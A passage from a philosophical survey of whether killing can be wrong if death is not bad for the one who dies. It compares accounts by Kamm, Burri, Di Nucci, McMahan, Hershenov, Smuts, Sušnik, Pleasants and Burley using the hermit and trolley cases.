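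Her account faces a problem that also arose for Sen. Suppose a murderer has tied five people to a track and sent a trolley towards them, and you can save them only by pushing a very large man off a bridge into its path. If we have rights because killings are bad, it seems that you should push him, since one killing is better than five. Most people think you should not, and philosophers call this conflict the paradox of deontology.

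Frances Kamm answers that the main purpose of rights is to express people's inviolability, not to reduce the number of killings. A person's inviolability is how far morality forbids others to harm them without their consent. If you may not push the large man, everyone is more inviolable, including the five people on the track. The murderer who kills them ignores this status but does not lower it, just as breaking a rule doesn't change it. Kamm adds that being inviolable makes us more important. Shelly Kagan objects that if you *may* push the man, everyone becomes more "saveable", which is also a way of being important.

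Burri accepts Kagan's objection, so she drops the appeal to importance and asks which status best suits the kind of beings we are. She answers that beings who can direct their own lives should be highly but not completely inviolable, because we are also sentient and what happens to us matters. Concern for the general welfare can therefore sometimes outweigh a right. This seems a better answer than Kamm's, though people who care more about being rescued than about directing their own lives may disagree with Burri about which status suits them.

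Burri believes that death is bad for us, partly because it thwarts our agency. Her argument from fittingness would work without this belief, but her account of the exceptions depends on it. In an example from Robert Nozick, thugs throw an innocent man down a well while you are at the bottom. He will survive if he lands on you, but you will die unless you vaporise him first with a ray gun. Burri argues that you may impose on him only as much harm as he would have a duty to accept for your sake if he could avoid hitting you. She thinks he would have to toss a coin, so you may expose him to a 50 per cent chance of death. If death does not harm anyone, it is unclear what this calculation measures.

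People who have the main say over their own bodies can consent to be killed, so voluntary euthanasia need not violate anyone's rights. Burri leaves open whether we should treat human beings who are not persons the same way as those who are. She suggests that Nozick's formula, "utilitarianism for animals; Kantianism for people", may be appropriate if sentience is the only morally relevant thing about animals.

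### Not wanting to be killed

A simpler view, which Di Nucci (2016) calls the liberal account in *Analysing the Wrongness of Killing*, doesn't appeal to worth or status. It holds that killing someone is wrong if and only if they do not want to be killed. This gives the right verdict about the prisoner of war, makes consent decisive, and doesn't depend on whether death is bad.

Di Nucci thinks that the view is false as it stands, because attackers and enemy soldiers do not want to be killed either, yet killing them is sometimes permissible. He therefore keeps only its second half, that a killing is not wrong unless the victim has a preference against it. This implies that some killings are not wrong, but it cannot explain why killing the hermit is wrong. It would be better to say that a victim's wish not to be killed is a pro tanto reason against the killing, which something like self-defence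 can outweigh. Marquis qualified his own claim in a similar way.

The liberal account has more trouble with victims who have no opinion about being killed. Fetuses have none, and Di Nucci thinks the same may be true of newborns, people in comas and people with very severe cognitive disabilities. We could ask what they would want if they could think about it, but then we would need a reason not to ask this about fetuses too. Another option is to appeal to consent instead of the victim's wishes, since a newborn has not agreed to be killed. But a lettuce has not agreed either, so the lack of consent does not by itself make killing wrong.

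Di Nucci thinks it may be easier to claim that some animals have an attitude against being killed. McMahan thinks very few do, because an animal can flee from danger without having any idea of its life continuing or ending.

### The dignity of conscious subjects

Ebert rejects all accounts that give infants and animals a lower status than adults. He argues that a sharp moral line between persons and everyone else is arbitrary, because the capacities that supposedly make someone a person come in degrees and all life is related through evolution. He thinks a line around the human species is also arbitrary.

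His own proposal, the dignity of subjectivity account, bases the wrongness of killing on phenomenal consciousness, the capacity to have experiences of any kind. He treats this capacity as all or nothing. Anyone who has it is a somebody, however simple their thoughts. Infants, later-stage fetuses, adults with severe cognitive impairments and many animals have it, so the basic reason not to kill a normal adult applies equally to them.

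On this account, the wrongness of killing does not depend on how much the victim loses, so the account can still hold if death is neither good nor bad for the one who dies. The wrongness also does not come from a lack of consent, which infants and animals can neither give nor refuse. At most, consent could release other people from a duty they already have. But if the reason not to kill is the same for people and chickens, it seems that we must either condemn killing one chicken to save five or allow killing one person to save five.

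### Drawing the line

Suppose that death is neutral, and that someone kills a hermit, a newborn or a dog painlessly and in secret. The accounts disagree about whether this wrongs the victim:

| Account | Hermit | Newborn | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ewin | Yes, if he belongs to a society | Depends on the society's rules | Depends on the society's rules |
| McMahan | Yes | No, if newborns are below the threshold | No |
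| Burri | Yes | Left open | Left open |
| Liberal account | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Ebert | Yes | Yes | Yes |

McMahan's threshold raises problems even for older children. If people's worth comes from their autonomy, a four-year-old may not have enough of it, since planning a life requires imagining different futures and choosing between them. But killing a four-year-old seems at least as wrong as killing an adult. Children also develop gradually, and nothing that happens on any particular day seems important enough to explain the large change in moral status that comes with crossing the threshold.

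McMahan considers replacing the line with a broad band. Infants of up to a year or two clearly lack autonomy, and children of six or seven clearly have it. In between, it may be indeterminate whether a child is autonomous, and the child may have an intermediate status, which gorillas and other higher primates might share. This makes the change less abrupt, but he cannot say what makes it wrong to kill someone with this status, or how wrong it is. He also considers whether the potential to become autonomous is enough to warrant respect. That would protect all children except the most severely impaired, but it might protect fetuses as well.

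McMahan faces a further problem about people above the threshold. If certain capacities give people their worth, those who have more of them should apparently have more worth. John Rawls pointed out that every point inside a circle is equally inside it, and perhaps worth is like this. We treat competence in a similar way, since cleverer adults have no greater right to make their own decisions. McMahan is not satisfied with this comparison, because extra intelligence may not help with a simple decision, but worth is not *for* anything, so it is harder to see why extra capacities should make no difference to it. He also suggests a better reply, that anyone who understands that being killed would end their plans can be fully opposed to it, so greater intelligence cannot make their opposition more autonomous.

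Ebert's line has fewer troubling exclusions, but it may not be much sharper. McMahan notes that scientists disagree about whether houseflies are conscious. He also thinks a fetus's brain becomes capable of consciousness somewhere between 20 and 28 weeks, and that there may be no exact moment when this happens. Welfarists have the same difficulty, since they also need to know which beings can fare well or badly, though they don't have to explain why persons are special. But if death is neutral, a newborn's capacity for welfare gives them no reason not to kill it painlessly, unless they count its lost future in some other way.

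### Authority over a life that does you no good

A welfarist may still wonder why we should respect someone's life if living on would not benefit them. Velleman answers that a person's good matters only if the person matters, so we would have no reason to care how the hermit's life went if we had no reason to care about the hermit. McMahan doubts that this is true in general, because pain would be bad even in a creature whose mind was too simple for it to matter as an individual. But he agrees that persons have a value independent of what is good for them.

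This does not show that we should keep them alive. McMahan denies that persons are like precious objects, of which the world should contain as many as possible, and he thinks that respecting people can sometimes mean helping them to die. The objection to killing the hermit must therefore rest mainly on his authority over his own life. Someone can have authority over a thing that is currently doing them no good, as the trespass case shows. You had no use for your spare bed that weekend, but the man who slept in it cannot justify this by showing that you lost nothing.

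Ng would presumably say that we have rights over our houses only because such rights are generally useful. If death is neutral, a right to decide whether one lives is much less useful, though it might still reassure people. But this reply does not work well for the prisoner of war. He knew that his decision would bring him only pain, yet it still seems that his comrades had to respect it.

A welfarist could instead say that it is bad for the prisoner if his comrades override his decision. McMahan himself took a similar view in 1992, counting the violation of a victim's autonomy as a further harm. But then the stranger also harmed the hermit while the hermit was still alive, so premise 1 of the hermit argument is false. This reply therefore keeps premise 3 but gives up premise 1, and the argument needs both.

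The hermit may have wanted to live only because he wrongly believed that death would be bad for him. We sometimes override wishes that rest on mistakes. McMahan thinks it would have been permissible to try to stop members of the Heaven's Gate cult from killing themselves in the belief that extraterrestrials would carry them off to a better life. The justification was that stopping them would be good for them. If death is neutral, overriding the hermit's wish would do him no good, so the usual justification is missing.

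### Killing and interrupting

The most serious complaint is that these accounts do not explain what is wrong with *killing*. Di Nucci raises it against the liberal account, which he calls "empty". Interrupting people is also wrong only if they do not want to be interrupted. Most people mind being killed much more, but he thinks that on the liberal account the two wrongs would still be of the same kind. He prefers Marquis's account in this respect because it includes something we lose specifically by being killed, our future. But he doubts that this loss is enough to make killing wrong, since he thinks it is not wrong to kill someone who has no preference against it. The Deluded Pessimist is a counterexample if death is bad for him.

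The natural reply to the complaint, that killing harms the victim far more than an interruption does, is unavailable if death is neutral. One could say instead that disregarding someone's decision is worse the more the decision matters to them. This is plausible, and it applies even to people who care about the wrong things. But it implies that murder is less wrong if the victim is less keen to live, which conflicts with the idea that all murders of persons are equally wrong.

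A better reply appeals to how much the killer decides for the victim. Someone who interrupts you decides whether you finish a sentence, while a killer decides that you will never make another decision. This is equally true of every victim, whatever their age or mood. It also fits McMahan's description of murderers as claiming an authority over a life that belongs only to the person who lives it. An Epicurean can object that the dead do not miss making decisions, but the complaint is about what the killer presumed to decide, which happened while the victim was alive.

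McMahan also works out what respect requires from intuitions about cases, which leaves his account more open to the charge that it is empty. If we call an act disrespectful mainly because it seems wrong, we cannot explain why it is wrong by saying that it is disrespectful. Burri does better, because she starts from people's capacity to direct their own lives and argues that certain rights suit beings who have it. The same idea explains what is wrong with the trespass and with pushing the large man off the bridge, and why consent makes a difference. Like hers, explanations that appeal to welfare must eventually rest on something they don't explain.

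Authority alone still does not seem enough to make killing one of the worst things we can do to anyone. McMahan suggests that convention may partly determine what counts as disrespect, as it determines what counts as bad manners. If everyone regards killing as the gravest insult, a killer who is aware of this gravely insults the victim, whether or not death is bad for the victim. But people presumably regard killing that way because they think death is terrible, so the convention might not last long in a society of convinced Epicureans.

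## Epicureans who still condemn killing: Hershenov and Smuts, 2007 to 2020

An account of murder that relies only on the hermit's authority over his own life leaves out the forty years he would have enjoyed. Most people would want to mention those years, and some Epicureans think they can. David Hershenov, in 2007, and Aaron Smuts, in 2012, both denied that death is bad for the one who dies. They still accepted that more life would have been good for most people who die, and thought this might help explain why killing is wrong.

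### Preventing a benefit

Burkhardt (2019), in *Epicureanism and the Wrongness of Killing*, explains that Hershenov thinks killing is wrong because it keeps the victim from the good things a longer life would have brought. On this view, the stranger did not harm the hermit but did stop him from benefiting.

Hershenov reconciles this with Epicurus by separating the event of death, which a doctor might time at 10:33 p.m., from the state of being dead. He takes Epicurus to deny only that the state is bad. To show that it is bad, we would have to compare it with being alive, and Hershenov thinks we can't, because "the dead are not in any state at all". But we can say when the hermit would have benefited from living, because he would have enjoyed next summer while it lasted. We can therefore say that living through it would have been good for him without finding a time at which he is worse off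 for missing it.

Hershenov accepts premise 1 of the hermit argument, that death does not leave the hermit worse off, but rejects premise 3, that an act is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off. His objection to the killing still appeals only to welfare, so a welfarist about wrongness in Ng's sense could agree with it. McMahan's fallback was similar, but he thought it made death bad only in a quasi-impersonal way, whereas Burkhardt takes Hershenov to rely on the victim's own interest in a longer life.

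Hershenov hoped to save several other ordinary beliefs in the same way. Don (2022) quotes the paper's conclusion in *That article I mentioned at the on line Wednesday 8/17 meeting*, a post on an Epicurean forum. The conclusion lists the beliefs that more life is usually good, that it is prudent to try to stay alive, and that it is wrong to let people die when we could easily rescue them. If Hershenov is right, an Epicurean has a reason to step off the railway track in Fischer's example.

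Burkhardt doubts that the account is consistent. If someone kills you today, you will miss a party on Saturday, but only because the killing causes your death, and your death causes you to be dead on Saturday. So if killing can prevent good things, being dead can too. If preventing good things counts against being dead, then there is something bad about being dead, and Hershenov has given up his Epicureanism. If it doesn't, it is unclear why it should count against killing.

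Burkhardt also turns Hershenov's reasoning against him. Hershenov denies that the dead are deprived of anything, because to be deprived is to be in a deprived state, and the dead are in no state. But one could equally say that to be prevented is to be in a prevented state. In that case, it seems that the dead can't be prevented from enjoying good things either.

Hershenov might answer that "prevent" does not work like this. Contraception prevents a birth without putting anybody in a prevented state, and the stranger may have prevented forty good years without there being a hermit who now lacks them. This seems right about the word, but a defender of the deprivation account can use "deprive" just as loosely, to mean only that the hermit's life contains less good than it would have. The comparison also raises a problem for Hershenov, who has to explain why killing the hermit wrongs somebody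 and contraception does not. He can say, as McMahan does, that the hermit existed and the child never did. But if having existed is enough to make the hermit the victim of a prevented benefit, it is not obvious why it isn't enough to make him the victim of a loss.

Sasaki (2025), in *死の悪のエピクロス主義と殺人の不正さ*, a Japanese paper on whether Epicureans can explain why killing is wrong, objects that Hershenov's account is ad hoc. Suppose a thief destroys a parcel of books on its way to the hermit, who never learns that anyone sent it. Hershenov can say that the thief left the hermit worse off than he would have been. He needs to appeal to prevented benefits only for killing. An Epicurean could reply that killing deserves separate treatment because, unlike other wrongs, it removes the victim. That reply is fair, but the separate treatment changes very little, because the benefit that the killer prevents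 is exactly as large as the loss on the deprivation account. Hershenov therefore faces the same problem of Young and Old. If killing is wrong because of the life it prevents, and more wrong the more it prevents, killing Young is still 240 times as wrong as killing Old.

### Smuts's argument that death is a dead end

Smuts relies on experience instead of existence. He calls his position "innocuousism" and supports it with what he calls the Dead End Argument, which Philosophical Disquisitions sets out roughly as follows:

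1. Only experiences are good or bad for someone in themselves.
2. Being dead involves a complete absence of experience.
3. So being dead is not bad in itself.
4. An event is bad because of its effects if and only if it leads to something bad in itself.
5. So the event of death is not bad because of its effects.
6. An event is bad for someone only if it is bad in itself or bad because of its effects.
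7. So death is not bad for the one who dies.

The argument does not need the termination thesis, since a person who still existed as a corpse would have no experiences either. It also applies to a permanent coma. Karhu claims that killing someone is as wrong as putting them in a coma until death. This was a problem for strict Epicureans, who say that only the coma leaves the victim worse off. Smuts treats the two alike, because neither leads to any bad experiences.

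The usual objection to the first premise comes from Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that can give us any experiences we like. Many people would rather live in the real world, which suggests that experiences are not all that matters. Smuts replies that this does not show that having no experiences at all is harmful, because we may need experiences for anything to be good or bad for us even if they are not enough for a good life.

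Smuts spends most of his effort on the fourth premise, his causal test for badness, and defends it mainly by attacking the comparative test that the deprivation account relies on. Philosophical Disquisitions reports an example Feldman uses to support the comparative test. Joe can go to either of two colleges. At one he will study accounting and have a reasonably good life. At the other he will discover a passion for philosophy and have a much better one. Feldman thinks that choosing accounting would be bad for Joe, though nothing unpleasant follows from it. In a second example, a girl grows up where nobody may teach girls to read. Her life is reasonably good, but elsewhere she would have become a great poet. Most people would say that something bad has happened to her, but Smuts's test seems to imply that it hasn't.

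Smuts answers with another Joe, who would be equally fulfilled as a mathematician or a philosopher, except that the mathematics department has a great cappuccino machine and the philosophy department has a lousy one. He chooses philosophy. In Philosophical Disquisitions' version of the argument, the comparative test implies that Joe's life is now bad, all things considered, which is absurd.

But the comparative test does not imply this. It measures the value of an event, such as Joe's choice, and not the value of his life. Suppose his life as a philosopher is worth 5,000 units and better coffee would have added one. The value of the choice is then

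$$5{,}000 - 5{,}001 = -1.$$

A comparativist can say that Joe made a very slightly bad choice and has an excellent life. Calling the choice bad may sound odd, and "less good" is perhaps more natural when so little is at stake, but it is less natural in the case of the girl. Smuts's test implies that if someone drugged you so that you felt neither pleasure nor pain for the next forty years, the drug would be merely less good for you than not taking it, which few people would say.

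Comparativism also seems to count too many things as harms, such as not being a genius. Cushing presses this objection in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, another recent defence of Epicurus. There are possible worlds in which each of us is an immortal philosopher-king, and comparing our lives with those would make it a harm not to be one. Comparativists can avoid this result for death by considering only the nearest worlds in which the person doesn't die then, but Cushing replies that the same method makes it a harm not to be born rich or not to have a gift for basketball. A comparativist could accept that people would be better off with these advantages but deny that lacking them is grounds for complaint. "Harm" would then mean something less serious than it usually does, but the hermit's loss would be just as great.

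### Rejecting welfarism is only a start

Smuts has two replies to people who think his view permits killing. The first is that his view permits killing only if we add welfarism, which many philosophers reject. This is correct as far as it goes, since the conclusion of the hermit argument does not follow from premise 1 without premise 3.

Sasaki has two objections. The first is that welfare can matter morally even if welfarism is false. An act's wrongness plausibly depends at least partly on how the act affects the victim's welfare, and an Epicurean cannot say this about painless killing.

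This seems too strong as a claim about every wrong act, since the man who slept in your spare bed wronged you without affecting your welfare. But most people believe it about killing, and rejecting it is a problem for an Epicurean. The problem is smaller than it looks when we compare murders, because those who think that all murders of persons are equally wrong already deny that the size of the victim's loss affects how wrong a murder is. It is larger when somebody has to die. If a runaway train will hit either Young or Old, most people want to send it towards Old because he has less to lose. A strict Epicurean cannot give this reason. Smuts can, because he thinks that death is less good than living on, and by a larger amount for Young.

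Sasaki's second objection is that rejecting welfarism removes an argument that killing is permissible without explaining why killing is wrong. Smuts says only that there is more to say. He could appeal to the harm that killing does to other people, but then a massacre would be bad only for the survivors, and there would be little objection to killing people whom everyone hated. He could also say that the wrongness of killing needs no explanation, but that would make his reply about welfarism unnecessary.

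### Wronged but not harmed

Cushing gives an explanation that Smuts could borrow. He holds that we are harmed only if we suffer, and admits that this has odd results. It implies that a failed murder is worse for the victim than a successful one, and that Julius Caesar would not have been harmed if he had died too quickly to recognise Brutus. But Cushing thinks we can *wrong* people without harming them.

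Nagel used the example of a man whose friends betray him behind his back to show that people can suffer misfortunes they never feel. But Cushing thinks we call the betrayal a misfortune partly because we imagine the man finding out about it. If he found out and sincerely didn't mind, we would say that it had never harmed him, though what his friends did was still wrong. Cushing also considers the argument that the descendants of slaves should not be paid restitution because they are better off than they would have been if their ancestors had stayed in Africa. He says that even if this were true, it would be irrelevant, because enslaving people was wrong however they would have fared otherwise.

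Killing is wrong, on this account, because people have a right of self-determination and a killer destroys what that right depends on. The killer wrongs the victim while acting, when the victim is still alive, so nobody has to search for a harm among the dead. This gives Smuts most of what he needs. The objection to killing the hermit concerns the hermit himself, and it does not depend on whether death is bad for him. (Cushing is fairly sure that Epicurus would not have liked it.)

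Cushing says that killing *robs* the victim's right of its basis, but the hermit never exists without that right, because it disappears only when he does. An opponent can therefore ask Cushing the question that Burkhardt asked Hershenov: if the dead cannot be deprived of summers, how can they be robbed of self-determination? Cushing could answer that killing is wrong because of what the killer presumes to decide, not because of any condition the victim ends up in. That answer seems correct, and it is close to the view that people have authority over their own lives. But it gives the forty lost years no weight, so it does not answer Sasaki's first objection.

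### Duties and the less good

In his other reply, Smuts gives those years some weight, suggesting that if death is less good than living on, perhaps we have an obligation to prevent it. This rejects premise 1 of the hermit argument, so a welfarist could object to the killing in the ordinary way.

Smuts's paper also gives a reason to doubt that the obligation exists. If he applies his causal test to goodness as well as badness, an anaesthetic isn't good for a surgical patient, because it leads only to an absence of pain. Philosophical Disquisitions reports two replies. One is that the test at least explains why withholding the anaesthetic is bad, since that leads to agony. The other is that giving it is not really good, only far less bad, because nobody wants to be in a position to need it. Smuts adds that this fits the surgeon's duty to give it, because duties tend to be about preventing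 the bad, not promoting the good.

If duties are like this, the second reply on killing faces a problem. By Smuts's own test, the stranger brings about nothing bad. Leaving the hermit alone would only have let 60 units of good come about, which looks like promoting the good. A surgeon who withholds an anaesthetic for ten minutes would then violate a clearer duty than someone who painlessly kills a healthy man.

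Smuts says only that duties *tend* to be about preventing the bad, so killing could be an exception, and there is a reasonable argument that it is. We may have no duty to make a stranger happy, but we do have a duty not to stop them from being happy. Giving somebody the drug that takes away all feeling, for example, would obviously be a serious wrong, though it causes no pain. If this is right, there are strong duties not to make people's lives less good, and Smuts can object to killing on the same grounds. But he would have to take back the remark about duties, at least where one person interferes with another. It would also be harder to see why he distinguishes "bad" from "less good" if both can make an act equally wrong.

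### A disagreement about a word

Travis Timmerman argued in 2019 that Epicureans face a dilemma. Frugé reports in *Epicureanism and Skepticism about Practical Reason* that, for Timmerman, any acceptable view must allow people to have a self-regarding reason (one that comes from how their own life will go) to go on living if this would give them more well-being overall, and to stop living if it would give them less. If Epicureans deny this, they must say that, as far as your own welfare is concerned, it makes no difference whether you step off the railway track. If they accept it, they differ from the deprivation account only in terminology.

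Sasaki illustrates the second possibility with the Suita campus of Osaka University, which covers about 100 hectares. If one person calls a place large when it covers at least 80 hectares, and another only when it covers at least 150, they will disagree about whether the campus is large but not about its size. Similarly, when killing the hermit leaves him with a life worth 100 instead of 160, a deprivation theorist calls this bad for him, Hershenov calls it a prevented benefit, and Smuts calls it less good. All three use their phrases in exactly the same cases, namely when the victim's future would have been good on balance.

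Timmerman was asking whether death is bad for the one who dies and what self-regarding reasons we have concerning it. Sasaki extends the argument to the wrongness of killing and considers how Hershenov could resist it. Hershenov might argue that one condition can be worse than another only if both have a value, and that being dead has none. Whether we may call the prevented good a harm would then be a real question, not just a matter of usage. This would be a good reply to someone who thought that being dead has a low value. It is less effective against someone who compares two whole lives, because both lives have a value.

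How the dilemma affects Smuts depends on what he says about duties. If making a life less good can be just as wrong as making it bad, he can condemn killing for the same reasons as a deprivation theorist, and their disagreement seems to be only verbal. If our duties about the less good are weaker, the disagreement is real, but we have weaker reasons not to kill people than people have supposed. Both results are unwelcome to Smuts, but the first is less serious because it would make his Epicureanism less distinctive without making it permissible to kill anyone.

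### Choosing dinner without knowing when you will die

A strict Epicurean may prefer to deny that we have any self-regarding reason to live longer. Frugé argues that this would ruin our reasoning about much more than death. He grants that something can directly raise or lower your welfare only while you exist. The deprivation account is consistent with that, because the hermit would have been alive to enjoy his extra summers. To block the account, an Epicurean must add that goods you would have had after the time of your actual death do not count as possible goods for you.

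Frugé imagines someone who drives seventeen hours to hike the Appalachian Trail and has a fatal stroke on getting out of the car. Without the stroke, the hiker would have enjoyed nearly the whole trail and then died of an infected blister. The Epicurean's added claim implies that the longer life is no better when judged from the shorter one, even though the hike obviously counts as good when judged from the longer one. Frugé finds it arbitrary that the verdict should depend on which life the hiker actually gets.

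An Epicurean could avoid this by saying that only what actually happens has any value, but then choosing between possible dinners would make no sense. If the options are shepherd's pie, lasagna and quiche, you will eat only one of them, and on this view it would be a mistake to think that the other two would have been good as well.

The weaker claim causes trouble too, because even small decisions can affect how long we live. Suppose one option gives you a 20 per cent chance of a life worth 100 units and an 80 per cent chance of one worth 70, while another gives you a 30 per cent chance of 90 and a 70 per cent chance of 80. The expected values are

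$$0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 70 = 76 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.3 \times 90 + 0.7 \times 80 = 83,$$

so you choose the second option, and end up with the life worth 80. If nothing after your actual death counts, we must remove everything later than that from the other lives. The lives in the first option are longer, and if their last years would have been bad, removing them might raise their values to 120 and 90. The first option is then worth

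$$0.2 \times 120 + 0.8 \times 90 = 96,$$

and you chose wrongly. You could not have avoided the mistake even with perfect knowledge of all the chances and values, because you did not know when you would die. (Frugé also reduces the life you actually get from 80 to 65. This seems to be a slip, since nothing comes after its own end, but the first option scores higher either way.)

Frugé concludes that death can make us worse off, because we can be more confident that our practical reasoning is roughly reliable than that Epicureanism is true. If that reasoning were hopeless, we would have no reason to trust it when it leads us to Epicureanism.

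An Epicurean might try to avoid this problem by judging lives only by how good they are while they last, ignoring their length. The Epicurean could then still say that lasagna is better than quiche. But this view would also seem to allow you to run across a motorway for a slightly better lasagna, provided that any collision would be instantly fatal. Epicurus's sage might not be tempted to do so, because he thinks that pleasure has a limit and that he has already reached it.

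### Bad for a life but not for a person

In *Death as a fact of life*, Sušnik (2020) also separates how well someone is doing from how long they live, but does not conclude that length is unimportant. Following Shelly Kagan, he distinguishes a person, who consists of a body and a mind, from that person's life, which is something like a series of events or facts. Something is good or bad for a person only if it changes their body or mind, but many other facts can make their life better or worse.

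Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever, illustrates the difference between how well a person is doing and how well their life is going. Suppose the gods also give him a strong desire to roll stones. He is now doing well, but his life is still empty. Dying young can make your life worse, because the early ending is a fact about your life. But being dead does not change your body or mind for the worse, so Sušnik argues that it isn't bad for *you*.

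To support this, he imagines a woman who has thirty years of the greatest pleasure anyone could experience and then dies painlessly in her sleep. A longer life would have contained more pleasure, but it is puzzling to say that she would have been better off, because she was already as well off as possible at every moment of her life.

An atemporalist will not find this puzzling. If each year is worth 10 units, thirty years are worth 300 and sixty years are worth 600. The claim that the longer life would have been better for her does not imply that she was badly off during the shorter one. It compares the two lives as wholes, as Bramble's whole-life welfarism does. Sušnik can insist that this compares her lives and not two conditions of her. Here too, the two sides may disagree only about wording.

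Sušnik gives a reason to think the distinction matters. Suppose you could choose between two lives as an architect. In the first, you are famous until a week after your death, when your bridge collapses and ruins your reputation. In the second, nobody appreciates you until a decade after your death. He thinks most people would choose the second, although the fame would come too late to do them any good. His explanation is that we sometimes care more about our lives than about ourselves.

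He does not apply this to murder, but we can. The stranger made the hermit's life worse, whether or not being dead is bad for the hermit. A life cannot be wronged, so an objection on the hermit's behalf has to be that the life was his and that he cared how it went. This is a better reason than the one against burning a painting, and an Epicurean could accept it. It would not cover a victim who did not care how their life went, such as McMahan's Deluded Pessimist, unless people have a claim to a good life even when they do not want one.

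Sušnik also makes a concession that matters more for killing than for the fear of death. He thinks that a fatal disease with no symptoms harms the person who has it, even if they never learn of it and die in their sleep, because it changes their body. He allows that the *event* of death can also be bad for a person if it changes them in this way, and insists only that being dead is not. But the stranger caused the hermit's death, and that event certainly changed the hermit's body. If a disease can harm a man who never notices it, it is hard to deny that a killing can too.

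## Moral certainty and moral uncertainty as replies, 2008 to 2025

Hershenov and Smuts both tried to explain why killing is wrong if death is not bad for the victim. An Epicurean could instead maintain that killing is wrong without explaining why. Most people are sure that the stranger should not have killed the hermit, though few of them have a theory of why, and perhaps they may stay sure even if every theory fails. An Epicurean could also point out that nobody has proved death to be harmless. The chance that death harms the victim seems to be a reason not to kill people, much as the chance that a gun is loaded is a reason not to fire it at anyone.

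### Certainties without grounds

The appeal to certainty comes from *On Certainty*, a set of notes in which Ludwig Wittgenstein responded to G. E. Moore. Moore had held up his hands, said "Here's one hand and here's another", and claimed to have proved that things exist outside our minds. Wittgenstein did not doubt that Moore had hands, but he denied that Moore *knew* it, because we say we know something when we can give grounds for it, and Moore had no grounds more certain than the fact itself. If Moore had really doubted whether he had hands, looking at them would not have helped, since he would have had as much reason to doubt his eyes. We never work out that we have hands or that the floor will hold us, and our certainty about these things shows in how we act.

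Pleasants (2009), in *Wittgenstein and Basic Moral Certainty*, argues that we are certain about some moral matters in the same way. His two main examples are that death is bad and that it is wrong to kill an innocent person who threatens nobody. He thinks we can't doubt or justify either one, and that neither needs justification. Someone who pointed at a child in a playground and announced that they *knew* it would be wrong to kill that child would alarm us more than someone who had never considered the question.

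Fred Feldman once called it a notorious scandal that moral philosophers cannot explain why it is wrong to kill people. Pleasants thinks their explanations fail in much the same way as Moore's proof. His main target is the deprivation account. L. W. Sumner described murder as the ultimate form of theft, and Marquis says that it inflicts one of the greatest possible losses. Pleasants objects that we understand loss and theft from cases in which the victim is still there to miss what is gone. He thinks it is a hopeless understatement to call the end of a person's existence one more loss, even a very large one. He asks us to imagine a letter of condolence explaining that death is troubling partly because the deceased has stopped receiving life's benefits.

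Audiences tend to laugh when he reads such explanations to them, but this is little evidence against the explanations. If a friend's house burned down, it would be tactless to write and explain how heat breaks down timber, but the explanation would still be correct, and useful to anyone who wanted to know how fires spread. A bereaved person already knows that death is bad and doesn't need a theory of why, but a doctor choosing between two patients, or a philosopher considering an argument about a hermit, may need one.

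Manhire, in a thesis on moral certainty, notices that when Pleasants writes "killing is wrong" he usually means *wrongful* killing, which makes the claim a tautology. Someone who thought it permissible to kill the hermit could agree that wrongful killing is wrong. The claim that it is wrong to kill innocent people who threaten nobody is more useful, because the hermit is such a person. If we are certain that killing him is wrong, the conclusion of the hermit argument is false, and so is at least one of its premises. Pleasants would reject premise 1, on which death does not leave the hermit worse off, since he thinks the wrongness of killing is bound up with the badness of death. An Epicurean, who accepts that premise, cannot give this reply.

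### Murderers, slave-owners and exceptions

Rummens and Brice objected in 2013 that if everyone is certain that killing innocent people is wrong, it is puzzling that people have done so much of it. Pleasants replies to both in *If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is* (2015).

Rummens argues that moral certainties differ from certainties about the physical world because we can violate them. A murderer can break a rule he accepts, whereas nobody who believes that people have no wings can jump out of a window and fly away. Pleasants answers that you can jump out of the window and flap your arms, but you will suffer the consequences, just as a murderer suffers guilt and punishment. Being certain that killing is wrong means being certain that one *should not* do it, which is compatible with doing it.

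Brice objected that "innocent" and "person" mean different things in different societies, so our certainty belongs only to people who live as we do. Slavery and the Nazi genocide seem to be obvious evidence for this. Pleasants replies that every society is certain that killing is wrong but makes exceptions, and that only the exceptions vary. On his account, Germans under the Nazis remained certain that it was wrong to kill people they recognised as people, but learned to regard others as dangerous non-persons. He says people in slave-owning societies could see that slaves suffered terribly, but thought slavery natural and inevitable. He compares this to the way most of us briefly pity people dying of hunger in distant countries, then change the subject.

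Pleasants argues that, despite so many exceptions, moral certainty survives in our immediate reactions, because killing horrifies most people even when they believe it is justified. He mentions the visceral reactions of Himmler and Eichmann to mass killings that they had approved. But people at such scenes recoil partly from blood, terror and pain, and surgery makes many people feel faint too. The hermit argument concerns only painless killing, since the hermit died asleep and felt nothing. Horror at seeing a massacre is therefore weak evidence that we are certain a painless killing wrongs its victim.

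Pleasants also suggests that our certainty reflects our nature as vulnerable social animals with a deep interest in living together peacefully. Manhire remarks that this might look like an explanation of why murder is wrong, which Pleasants said nobody could give. Hermarchus could have accepted such an explanation, which, like his own, appeals to what the living gain from not killing each other.

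### Burley keeps only one of the certainties

Before he entered this debate, Burley (2008) tentatively accepted the Epicurean view that we cannot rationally judge death to be bad, but held that for moral reasons we should apply this conclusion only to our own deaths. He went further in a 2010 paper, which Manhire quotes at length, and used the idea of moral certainty to defend Epicureans.

His argument turns on an apparent inconsistency. Pleasants says that killing is wrong because it makes someone dead, and that this is among the worst harms there are. But if killing is wrong *because* death is bad, our certainty about killing rests on something more fundamental, and so isn't basic. If it really is basic, it needs no support, and it will survive even if we stop believing that death is bad. An Epicurean can therefore go on being certain that killing is wrong while denying that the victim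 loses anything. (Pleasants could say that neither certainty rests on the other and that we hold both together. His 2015 paper mentions Burley's amendment but does not argue against it.)

Burley defends giving up one certainty and keeping the other by claiming that our attitudes to death are less consistent than our attitudes to killing. People say that an old man who died in his sleep had a good innings, but nobody says this of an old man whose nephew smothered him. Burley also thinks the belief that death is bad causes needless distress, so an Epicurean may reasonably try to talk us out of it. *The Badness of Death is Not a Universal Moral Certainty* (2023) agrees with him that people don't have one fixed attitude to death. But varied attitudes to death are no evidence that it is *never* bad. Most people are also quite consistent about the death of a healthy person of twenty, while they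 disagree about abortion and killing in war. Much of the contrast disappears if we compare typical deaths with typical killings.

Burkhardt finds this combination of views unsatisfying. Burley relies on McMahan's point that a theory must be more compelling than a firm conviction to dislodge it, but McMahan was defending the conviction that death is bad. Epicureans usually say that the popularity of this conviction is no argument for it. Burkhardt thinks they become "fist-pounding moral conservatives" if they then say that the wrongness of killing needs no argument because everyone is sure of it. He admits that this is not a contradiction, and Burley does have a reason for treating the two convictions differently, though not a very strong one.

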